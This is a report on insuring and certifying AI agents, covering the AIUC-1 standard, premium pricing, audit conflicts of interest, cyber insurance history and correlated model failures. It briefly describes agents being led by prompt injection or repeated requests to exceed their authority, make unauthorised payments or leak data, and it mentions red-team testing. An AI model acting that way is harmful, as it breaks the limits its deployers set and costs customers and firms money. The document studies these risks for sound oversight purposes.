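The retailer could answer some of these questions well, for example by pointing to its $500 limit. It would have more trouble with the "rule of two", a security guideline that Trout and colleagues expect a competent manager to know. The rule says that an agent should have permission to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and either communicate externally or make important internal changes. The refund agent does all three when it reads a customer's message, looks up the order and sends money. Requiring a person to approve each payment would reduce the danger, but then the agent could no longer issue refunds on its own.

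The owner should also put questions to the insurer. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* suggests asking whether the policy wording still applies if the company's own AI causes a loss without an attacker. The owner should also ask whether any required control is a warranty, a promise on which cover may depend. Chubb's guide raises this question about controls against payment fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a transfer.

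If the retailer had similarly warranted that a person would approve every refund above $500, it could lose its cover by raising that limit to $2,000 in March. Without a warranty or a duty to report changes, the insurer might not learn about the higher limit until the next renewal, because an annual questionnaire describes the agent only as it was when the retailer completed the form.

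## How does a safety standard tied to insurance for AI agents work?

A safety standard gives an insurer better evidence than a questionnaire does, because an outside firm tests the agent and examines its safeguards. From a questionnaire, the insurer learns only what the client knows and chooses to share. The main example for AI agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that the standard resembles SOC 2, a security audit that software start-ups use to reassure large customers.

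### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. AIUC's response to the board's consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists 51 requirements in six areas. *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Aguardic, reported 49 active requirements in March. The two requirements added since then appear to cover leaked passwords and security flaws in code that agents write.

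The table combines the July text with Aguardic's account of which areas were fully mandatory in March.

| Area | Requirements | What it means for a refund agent | Optional requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can read only the customer data it needs | None in March |
| Security | 10 | It resists prompt injection | Some |
| Safety | 12 | The vendor tests it before launch | Flagging risky outputs for staff, ongoing monitoring, letting users stop the agent |
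| Reliability | 4 | It cannot make unauthorised payments | None in March |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves changes to it | Quality management, transparency documents |
| Society | 2 | It does not help with cyberattacks or weapons | None in March |

Each requirement contains core controls, labeled "shoulds", and usually some supplemental ones, labeled "mays". Under the requirement on unsafe tool calls, the vendor should limit the agent to approved functions, check each call before it runs, cap transactions and log what the agent does. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a "may", so an agent can earn a certificate even if it pays refunds without anyone approving them.

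The standard also sets no figure for the transaction cap, so caps of $500 and $50,000 could both satisfy it. This is reasonable, since no single figure would suit both a shoe shop and a bank, and AIUC says the institution using an agent must decide how much risk to accept. But a buyer who sees only the certificate learns little about how much autonomy the agent has.

Some records that an insurer would want after an accident are also optional. The vendor must keep logs, but it doesn't have to capture the agent's full chain of steps or make the logs tamper-evident.

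### Who checks the agent, and how often?

AIUC accredits outside audit firms to assess a vendor's controls. It runs the technical tests itself, reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), written by the first accredited auditor, describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards.
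2. AIUC helps the vendor close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as false answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard.

Sensiba and BSI have also joined as audit firms. Sensiba writes the final audit report and sends it to AIUC, while BSI offers an audit of governance, policies and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Aguardic, auditors expect four kinds of evidence: technical records such as settings and logs, legal policies, proof that staff follow the procedures, and reports from outside testers.

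AIUC gives an example very close to the retailer's agent, in which an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The auditor would examine the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits and the records of its tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority or access restricted data. The report would list any faults, what the vendor did about them and how the agent performed in a retest.

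Fin, the customer-service platform, is another certified vendor. Its *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. A certificate normally covers particular products, not the whole company. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer has to check which version the auditor used.

An AI agent can change a lot in three months because its owner can reconfigure it in an afternoon. The standard requires a named person to approve important changes, such as a new model or the removal of a guardrail. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to go further and treat changes to transaction authority or approval thresholds as reasons for a fresh assessment. Under that advice, a retailer that raised its agent's refund limit from $500 to $2,000 would have to reassess the agent. But this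 was a recommendation to regulators, and the standard's own list of changes that need approval does not mention spending limits.

The retailer may not be the certified party. If it rents an agent from a certified platform, the testers examined the platform's product but not the retailer's refund policy or the credentials its system integrator chose. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent properly.

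### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), a company that makes AI voices, announced on 11 February that it was the first to have an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Businesses were running more than three million voice agents on its platform for work such as customer support, sales and scheduling.

ElevenLabs' AI voice agents were tested before they were insured. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports 5,835 tests across 14 categories of risk. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that AIUC bases its scenarios on documented AI failures. ElevenLabs said the results enabled "leading insurers", which it did not name, to offer the policy. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false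 statements that a model makes up.

A certificate does not automatically come with insurance. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026), an announcement from another compliance software company, describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that a business can pair with AI insurance. An insurer also needs to know what the agent does. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents for a law firm. The two might have the same model and guardrails, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more.

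There was about one test for every 500 agents, so the testers must have concentrated on what the agents share and could not have examined each customer's set-up. One customer might use its voice agent only to book appointments, while another connects the same product to a payment system. Evidence from the shared platform is more useful for pricing insurance for the appointment agent, because its risk depends less on what the customer added.

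Other insurers sell a lighter version of the same combination. Klaimee, a start-up, scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about its governance and runs more than 100 test probes. It uses the results to set a risk score and a price, and promises the whole package, including certification, in under 24 hours.

### Pricing without a history of losses

Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents. AI agents have a short record, and a new model may behave differently from the one that produced it. Trout and colleagues therefore propose using test results and usage data in place of a loss history. Their formula, in plainer words, is:

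premium = (cost per failure × failure rate × usage × safeguards × sector × correlated loss) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Insurers can estimate the cost per failure partly from similar human mistakes, since a data breach costs much the same whoever causes it. They can also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the agent, to learn how bad a failure might get. Under the proposal, they would estimate the failure rate from performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's normal work and count its mistakes. Ideally, they would get usage data from the model provider's records, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how heavily it uses agents.

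The next three terms are multipliers, which reduce the premium if below one and increase it if above one. Good safeguards lower the premium, as in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums vary by up to about 40% depending on engineers' findings, and that cyber insurers take off up to 25% for excellent security. An agent in financial services costs more to insure than the same agent managing a shop's stock. The last multiplier allows for correlated loss, in which one fault harms many clients at once. Trout and colleagues find this the hardest to estimate. They think the risk is low or manageable for now, mainly through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly.

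Suppose the retailer's agent takes 100,000 actions a year, one in 10,000 fails, and each failure costs $2,000. The expected loss is:

100,000 × 1/10,000 × $2,000 = $20,000 a year

If the multipliers are 0.9 for safeguards, 1.0 for sector and 1.2 for correlated loss, and the insurer wants a 10% margin, the premium is:

($20,000 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 1.2) ÷ 0.9 = $24,000 a year

These numbers are made up. The margin in this formula would also have to cover the insurer's staff, claims handling and any testing it funds, so a real premium would probably be higher.

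The formula could count a safeguard twice. If testers measure the failure rate with a transaction cap switched on, the result already includes the cap's benefit. An insurer that also gave a discount for the cap would charge too little. It could avoid this by testing the agent with and without the safeguard, or by giving discounts only for precautions that the tests did not measure, such as a good plan for shutting the agent down.

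### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

Without the multipliers and the margin, the premium equals the expected loss of $20,000. A control that halves the number of failures reduces the expected loss to $10,000, so the insurer can take at most $10,000 a year off the premium without losing money. It may offer less, perhaps because it doubts the test results or because the client can't get cover elsewhere. The table compares the full discount with a 25% discount, the top of the range in cyber insurance.

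| Yearly cost of the control | With the full $10,000 discount | With a 25% discount ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Retailer gains $6,000 | Retailer gains $1,000 |
| $8,000 | Retailer gains $2,000 | Retailer loses $3,000 |
| $15,000 | Retailer loses $5,000 | Retailer loses $10,000 |

The $8,000 control prevents more loss than it costs, but the retailer will buy it only if the insurer passes on most of the saving. The control costs $8,000 a year and saves 10 cents per action, so it breaks even at 80,000 actions a year. A shop whose agent takes 10,000 actions a year would save only $1,000.

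A deductible changes who benefits from the control. If the retailer must pay the first $2,500 of every loss, the insurer pays nothing for an isolated $2,000 failure. The retailer therefore saves the whole $10,000 and has a reason to install the control even without a discount. The insurer's pricing then matters mostly for rarer, larger losses.

Human approval of every action is hard to justify in this calculation. If an employee who costs $24 an hour spends 30 seconds on each of the 100,000 actions, approval costs $20,000 a year. That equals the entire expected loss, so approval would break even only if the employee caught every mistake. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% of actions would cost $1,000 and would pay for itself if it prevented more than 5% of the losses. An insurer that reasons this way will favour caps and selective review over approval of every action.

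The calculation also leaves out harm that nobody claims for. Suppose each failure costs customers another $1,500 in wasted time and missed payments, and none of them sues. The control prevents five failures a year, so it saves customers $7,500 on top of the $10,000 in insured losses. If it cost $15,000 a year, the total savings would exceed the cost, but neither the retailer nor the insurer would gain from paying for it. A lawmaker who wanted that control would have to require it or make the retailer liable for the customers' losses.

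### How much can a clean test result prove?

The whole example depends on the failure rate of one in 10,000, which is hard to confirm by testing. As a rule of thumb, if an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble its normal work, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

An agent that passed 5,835 such tests could still fail about once in 1,945 actions. At that rate, the retailer would have 51 failures a year and lose about $103,000, five times the expected loss in the example. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. After 100 probes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 failures a year.

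Adversarial tests don't fit this rule well, because testers choose attacks that are much harder to handle than an ordinary customer's message. An agent that resists every attack may do very well in normal use, or it may still misread the returns policy once a day. Trout and colleagues therefore use red teaming to estimate how bad a failure could be, and performance evaluations to estimate how often failures happen. They also warn that an agent may refuse a user's first request but comply by the tenth, so short tests can make it look safer than it is.

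Records of actual use could fill part of this gap. The retailer's agent takes 100,000 real actions a year, far more than any tester is likely to simulate, and an insurer with access to the logs could count the failures that somebody noticed. Many would be missed, because customers may complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but probably won't report one they receive by mistake. Having staff check a random sample of the agent's decisions would give a better estimate of the failure rate than either complaints or attacks.

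### What happens when the audited firm pays?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser raises several doubts about the arrangement. The vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows the audit covers. It also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged confidence in SOC 2. The accountants' professional institute governs SOC 2, but no outside body oversees AIUC when it accredits auditors.

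AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, whereas Underwriters Laboratories wrote standards and tested products but left insurance to others. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings, because bond issuers pay for their own ratings. This conflict of interest helped inflate ratings before the 2008 crash.

The best evidence on such conflicts comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the rest, they made several changes:

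- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so poor equipment or training alone did not cause the false readings.

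Plants with the reformed audits also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters accounted for much of the reduction. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because an auditor who expects to be checked has a reason to be honest regardless of who pays.

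One advantage of AIUC-1 over the old Gujarat system is that vendors can't shop around for a lenient tester, because AIUC runs the tests. They can still choose who reviews their documents. Participants in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with AIUC and Schellman, argue that an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't, which leaves little room for a cheap and easy version. This is only partly convincing, because AIUC decides what counts as a pass and earns money when vendors seek certification. Zeltser adds that a vendor can satisfy the auditor with documents alone for some safety and society requirements.

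AIUC could copy most of the Gujarat reforms without a law. It could assign auditors at random and pay them from pooled certification fees. It could also hire another laboratory to repeat a sample of its tests. This should be easier than measuring a chimney's emissions again, since a second tester can run the same prompts on the same version of the software. Document reviews would be harder to repeat because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a vendor's plan for handling failures is good enough, whereas the Gujarat auditors compared a reading with a numerical limit. A government that licensed private verifiers could impose similar rules on all of them.

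### Does AIUC lose money on a bad certificate?

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if the agents they certify cause losses. Credit rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. The Hartford boiler company also inspected the boilers it insured, so combining inspection and insurance can work well when the inspector loses money from its mistakes.

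How far this applies to AIUC depends on who pays the claims. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups, describes AIUC's product as certification bundled with insurance backed by carriers, so those carriers probably bear much of the loss.

Suppose AIUC would earn $40,000 from certifying a vendor whose agent is unsafe, and insuring this agent adds $100,000 to expected claims. If AIUC bears half of the claims, certifying the agent costs it $50,000, so it does better to refuse. If it bears 10%, the cost is $10,000 and it gains $30,000. These figures are invented too, and they leave out AIUC's reputation. A run of bad certificates could make the carriers withdraw, leaving AIUC with no insurance to sell. That risk does restrain AIUC, but slowly, because it receives the fee at once and the claims may take years.

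When a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay, and the founders' argument rests only on reputation. The carriers have a more direct interest in strict testing, since they pay for losses from problems the tests miss. They could insist that AIUC bear a substantial share of every loss, ask for the full test results as well as the certificate, and choose the auditors themselves.

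Even a strict tester can miss the same flaw in many agents. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed one kind of prompt injection, every certified agent could have the same weakness, and the carriers might discover it through claims from several vendors at about the same time.

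## Can insurers judge and reduce the risks of AI agents?

An insurer can make money from insuring AI agents without making any of them safer, as long as it charges its clients enough, as a group, to cover their losses. To make agents safer, it must also tell careful clients from careless ones, know which precautions work, and reward or require them. Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and much of the disagreement about insuring AI stems from disagreement over how well cyber insurers did these things.

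### How cyber insurance developed

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people. Insurers began to cover these costs, and later added other losses, such as those from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

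By 2012, US officials hoped that insurers would do for computers what the factory mutuals had done for cotton mills. That October, the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. They expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could change its rules.

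Schwarcz, who also co-wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, and Wolff argue that this mostly didn't happen. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep quiet about most other attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old claims a poor guide to new ones.

Insurers judged their clients mainly through long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), a second article by Schwarcz and Wolff, adds that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep these checks light. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less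 for its insurance.

The weakness of this approach became obvious in 2019 and 2020, when insurers faced a surge in ransomware claims they had not predicted. They doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Insurers also learned less than they could have from the attacks on their clients. They often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation of a breach, and these lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the report. Omitting this information could reduce what the insurer paid in lawsuits, but it left the client and the insurer knowing less about how to prevent the next breach.

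Insurers have since become stricter. Trout reports that they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but regulators and software companies were also promoting it.

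### Did cyber insurance make anyone safer?

Trout's best evidence that cyber insurers understand their risks is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, but Trout reports an industry loss ratio of only 32.4% for that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, when millions of people suddenly started working from home and attackers exploited security gaps that companies had not prepared for.

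If ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. But Trout also reports that premiums and loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. If so, claims per client must have fallen too, as we would expect if the new security requirements had worked. However, insurers had also narrowed their coverage, which reduces claims even if clients suffer just as many attacks. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a study like the Michigan fuel-tank study, comparing similar companies with and without the insurers' requirements.

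Good loss ratios are also weak evidence that an insurer can judge individual clients, as Trout acknowledges. Suppose one company expects to lose $10,000 a year and another $30,000, and the insurer charges each $25,000. The insurer has a healthy loss ratio of 80%, but neither company can lower its premium by improving its security.

The record of cyber insurance gives some support to both sides. Insurers learned to price the risk across a large group of clients and helped spread a few basic precautions. But CSIS estimates that the market needed about 20 years to mature, and says that even then it lacked a reliable way to verify clients' security.

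### Are AI agents harder to judge than computer networks?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have the same problems with AI, and often worse ones. Companies rarely have to report mistakes by their AI systems. Sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses it to write malware. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. Agents that order unwanted supplies or transfer money incorrectly are among the risks they consider harder for insurers.

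There is also little agreement on which safeguards work, beyond general ideas such as audits and red teaming. Some security gaps look basic. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. But an insurer can't tell from this how much such controls help without knowing how many of the other companies also lacked them.

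The outside scans that improved cyber insurance may be less useful for AI agents. In Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, while AI systems mostly run inside companies. A scan that can find an exposed server won't find the $500 refund limit in a retailer's settings. The software platform and the payment processor can see those settings, so an insurer may need their cooperation or the retailer's permission to see them too.

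Trout replies that every new risk lacks a record of past losses, and that this lack is weak evidence of how well insurers will eventually handle it. Testers can attack a working agent cheaply and repeatedly, whereas nobody could make nuclear reactors fail in order to price their insurance. Insurers also already know the cost of some losses agents could cause, such as copyright lawsuits. Many agent failures are plain mistakes, with no attacker adapting to each new defence.

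Trout's employer, AIUC, benefits if insurers accept this argument, although he did the research before he joined.

His point about testing is a good one, but it applies more to finding faults than to setting a price. As in the refund agent example, it would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000. Test results also go out of date, so insurers would need to repeat the tests often. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase between annual renewals.

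### What can a crude premium achieve?

Schwarcz and Wolff think premiums will do little for safety if insurers cannot tell good safeguards from bad ones and charge by a firm's size and sector. Trout argues that such premiums can still discourage excessive activity, because a firm that deploys more AI pays more. This would not make the retailer's agent more accurate, but if each action added 20 cents to the premium, the retailer would have a reason not to use the agent for tasks where it saves less than that.

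This works only if the premium depends on how much the client uses the agent. A premium based on revenue would stay the same if the retailer doubled its agent's workload while sales were flat. Even a charge per action would stay the same if the retailer raised the refund limit from $500 to $2,000. An insurer could account for both changes by basing the premium on how much money the agent pays out without approval. That figure is also fairly crude, but it is close to what the insurer is worried about, and it would be in the payment processor's records.

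### When does insurance reduce harm on balance?

In his wider framework, Trout first asks, as he does for the historical cases, how far an uninsured firm would fall short of the level of care at which another dollar spent on safety would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. He then asks whether the insurer will improve the firm's care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

To illustrate the first step, suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to other people, which is more than the firm could pay. A precaution that costs $30,000 a year would halve that chance.

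| | Start-up without insurance | Insurer covering the full $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $2 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving from the precaution | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Worth $30,000? | No | Yes |

The insurer could require the precaution and cut the premium by more than the precaution costs. But the start-up would still have to pay at least $50,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000 or $20,000 of its own money, so it has little reason to buy the policy. The firms that insurance could improve most may therefore not buy it voluntarily. This is one reason Trout wants the law to require cover for some AI risks.

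For the second step, Trout looks at the client, the risk, the insurer and the market:

| | Insurers tend to do more when | Insurers tend to do less when |
|---|---|---|
| Client | It is large and keeps good records | It is a consumer or a small business |
| Risk | One policy could cost the insurer a great deal | Losses are small, or claims arrive decades later |
| Insurer | It is a mutual or a specialist | It insures many unrelated things |
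| Market | One or a few insurers share it | Many insurers compete for new clients |

A mid-sized retailer with a $2 million policy from a general insurer falls in the right-hand column in nearly every row. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The retailer is more likely to get a questionnaire than a visit from an engineer. An insurer would have more reason to examine the platform that supplies refund agents to thousands of retailers, if it covered that platform for a large enough sum.

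The framework also helps with the problem of lawyers who limit liability instead of harm. That problem matters less when the client itself suffers the loss. If a retailer's agent sends a thousand mistaken refunds, there may be nobody to sue the retailer, and the retailer and its insurer both gain from finding out what went wrong. But if the same agent leaks customers' addresses, a frank report could become evidence against the retailer. Both sides of the debate want laws that make companies disclose more.

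### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria a risk should meet before insurers can cover it in the usual way. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Main problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
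| Maximum possible loss | It can survive the worst case | Bad code could disrupt services across an economy |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and damaged reputations can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to study | There is little data so far |
| Information asymmetry | The client doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify clients' systems and safeguards |
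| Adequate premium | The price covers losses and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | The policy pays enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright and liability rules are still changing |

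Jia and colleagues identify maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three most serious problems. CSIS's account of the same assessment lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

They also call their ratings subjective, and it is hard to give one rating to everything generative AI does. The refund agent would rate much better than their table suggests. If software limits it to $500 per refund and $20,000 per day, a typical mistake is small and the insurer knows the most it can lose in a day. An agent that installs new code on customers' computers might use the same model but have no such limit. Two of the three most serious problems therefore depend largely on how much autonomy the deployer gives the agent. The third, information asymmetry, determines whether the insurer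 can be sure that the limits are in place.

Jia and colleagues' survey of 600 people who make or influence their companies' insurance decisions found a hint of adverse selection. Businesses that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures, wanted more insurance. An insurer that can measure heavy use can charge for it, so heavy use alone is not a serious problem. Past failures are more worrying, since a client may not mention them unless the insurer asks, and perhaps not even then.

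### How one fault could affect a thousand firms

Insurance works best when clients' losses are unrelated. An insurer that covers houses in many regions can pay for a hurricane in one of them with premiums from the rest. AI risk is harder to spread this way when most deployments depend on just three model providers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year, whether the failures are independent or have a single cause. What differs is the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's losses typically fall from the average. If the failures are independent, it is:

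$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million

In most years between 4 and 16 firms will have a failure, and the insurer can plan for that. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the standard deviation is:

$1,000 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99.5 million

On average, the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Most real cases would fall in between, because firms that use the same model set up their agents differently.

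| How the failures are related | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $3 million |
| Weakly related (correlation of 0.1) | $10 million | $32 million |
| Three equally popular models that fail independently | $10 million | $57 million |
| One shared model | $10 million | $100 million |

Even a weak correlation between failures makes the total about ten times as variable as it would be if they were independent. Using three models instead of one helps, but less than we might hope.

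This affects the price as well as the insurer's survival. If failures are independent, $20 million, which is $10 million more than expected losses, would cover every claim in all but about two years in a thousand. If keeping that extra $10 million available costs the insurer 5% a year, it adds $500 to each firm's premium. With one shared model, the insurer needs $990 million beyond expected losses, which adds $49,500. Before other expenses, the premium rises from $10,500 to $59,500, although no firm has become more likely to suffer a loss. A large insurer would need to add less, because the same money can also cover unrelated risks such as earthquakes, but the shared risk would still cost more to insure than independent failures.

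In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a shared failure, crashing computers around the world. Trout puts the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars and the insured losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Cyber premiums did not rise much afterwards. Insurers coped partly because businesses bore most of the loss themselves.

Deployers cannot stop a model provider from making such a mistake, but they can limit their losses from it. If caps on agents' transactions reduced each firm's loss from $1 million to $100,000, their combined loss would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Insurers that cover shared failures have a strong reason to require those caps. Excluding such failures, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, protects insurers but weakens that incentive.

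### Errors, crimes and catastrophes

Insurers are best placed to judge ordinary errors, such as a wrong refund or an invented returns policy, because these are frequent and testers can reproduce them. Even Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers have for years sold narrow guarantees of how well an AI system will perform. It is less certain that insurers will reduce such errors by much. A retailer that loses money on every mistaken refund already has a good reason to fix its agent, and its insurer may not put much effort into a small client. Insurers could help more when the mistakes hurt someone else, such as customers wrongly refused a refund, but only if those customers can make the retailer pay. There seems to be no study yet of whether insured agents fail less often than similar uninsured ones.

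Crime is harder to price because criminals adapt. A test that an agent passed in March may not include a trick that thieves discover in June. AI is also making attackers more capable. Trout and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers can still get clients to adopt basic defences. The most dependable defences for agents are probably limits that hold even when an attack succeeds, such as a payment cap in code that the agent cannot change.

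Insurers might be better placed than individual firms to stop scams that move from one target to another. If one retailer blocks a refund scam, the thieves may move on to the next, so an insurer that covers many retailers gains by getting all of them to block it. Trout says cyber insurers have so far struggled to coordinate their clients in this way. Insurers also have no leverage over criminals who run their own agents, since criminals don't usually buy liability insurance for their attacks.

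The evidence is thinnest for catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude many of these risks or sell very little cover. Trout expects the same unless governments act. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge AI developers about 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to offer hardly any above $500 million.

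He still thinks insurers could do the most good here, because an insurer that might lose billions has a strong reason to study the danger and insist on safeguards. His main example is nuclear power. But American nuclear insurers had a monopoly, customers who were required to buy cover, and a limit on their payouts, none of which insurers of AI agents have by default.

Other catastrophes suggest that insurers do much better with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some discovered in court that their policies covered losses they thought they had excluded. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then restricted terrorism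 cover or stopped selling it. Insurers are in a similar position with silent cover for AI.

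## What can platforms and payment networks require of AI agents?

Platforms and payment networks can stop an AI agent directly, whereas an agent keeps working when an insurer refuses to cover it. A marketplace can decline to list the agent, a website can block it, and a card network can reject its payments.

How much this helps depends on what these firms check. An identity check establishes which agent is acting and which company runs it. A permission check establishes that someone with the right to allow the action has done so. Neither establishes safe behaviour, meaning that the agent does what its user wanted without harming anyone. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to spend up to $100 on running shoes. The agent passes both checks by proving its identity and showing the shopper's authorisation, then pays $95 to a fraudulent shop that never sends the shoes.

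### What marketplaces check before they list an agent

Salesforce runs AgentExchange, a marketplace where other companies offer agents and apps that work with its software. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* describes what a vendor must do before its product can be listed. The vendor scans its code with automated tools, tests the product by hand, and fixes or explains every problem it finds. Vendors that skip these tests rarely pass the review. The vendor then submits the product, usually with a working copy for the reviewers. Salesforce takes one or two weeks to check that the submission is complete, and its security team then tests the product for another three or four weeks.

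A vendor that fails cannot list its product. According to Salesforce's *Security Policy Requirements*, the installation buttons on a listing stay disabled until the product passes, but this prevents installation only from the marketplace's own pages.

The reviewers look for security vulnerabilities, such as code that lets a user open records they have no right to see. In a refund agent, that flaw could expose every customer's address. But the published procedure doesn't include running a thousand refund requests to count how many the agent gets wrong. Salesforce also warns that the security review is time-limited and may not detect every type of problem at first.

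Vendors must also have a security programme and tell customers about it. Salesforce recommends including an independent audit and a list of the sensitive data the product handles. A buyer can learn from this how carefully the vendor protects data, but very little about the agent's decisions.

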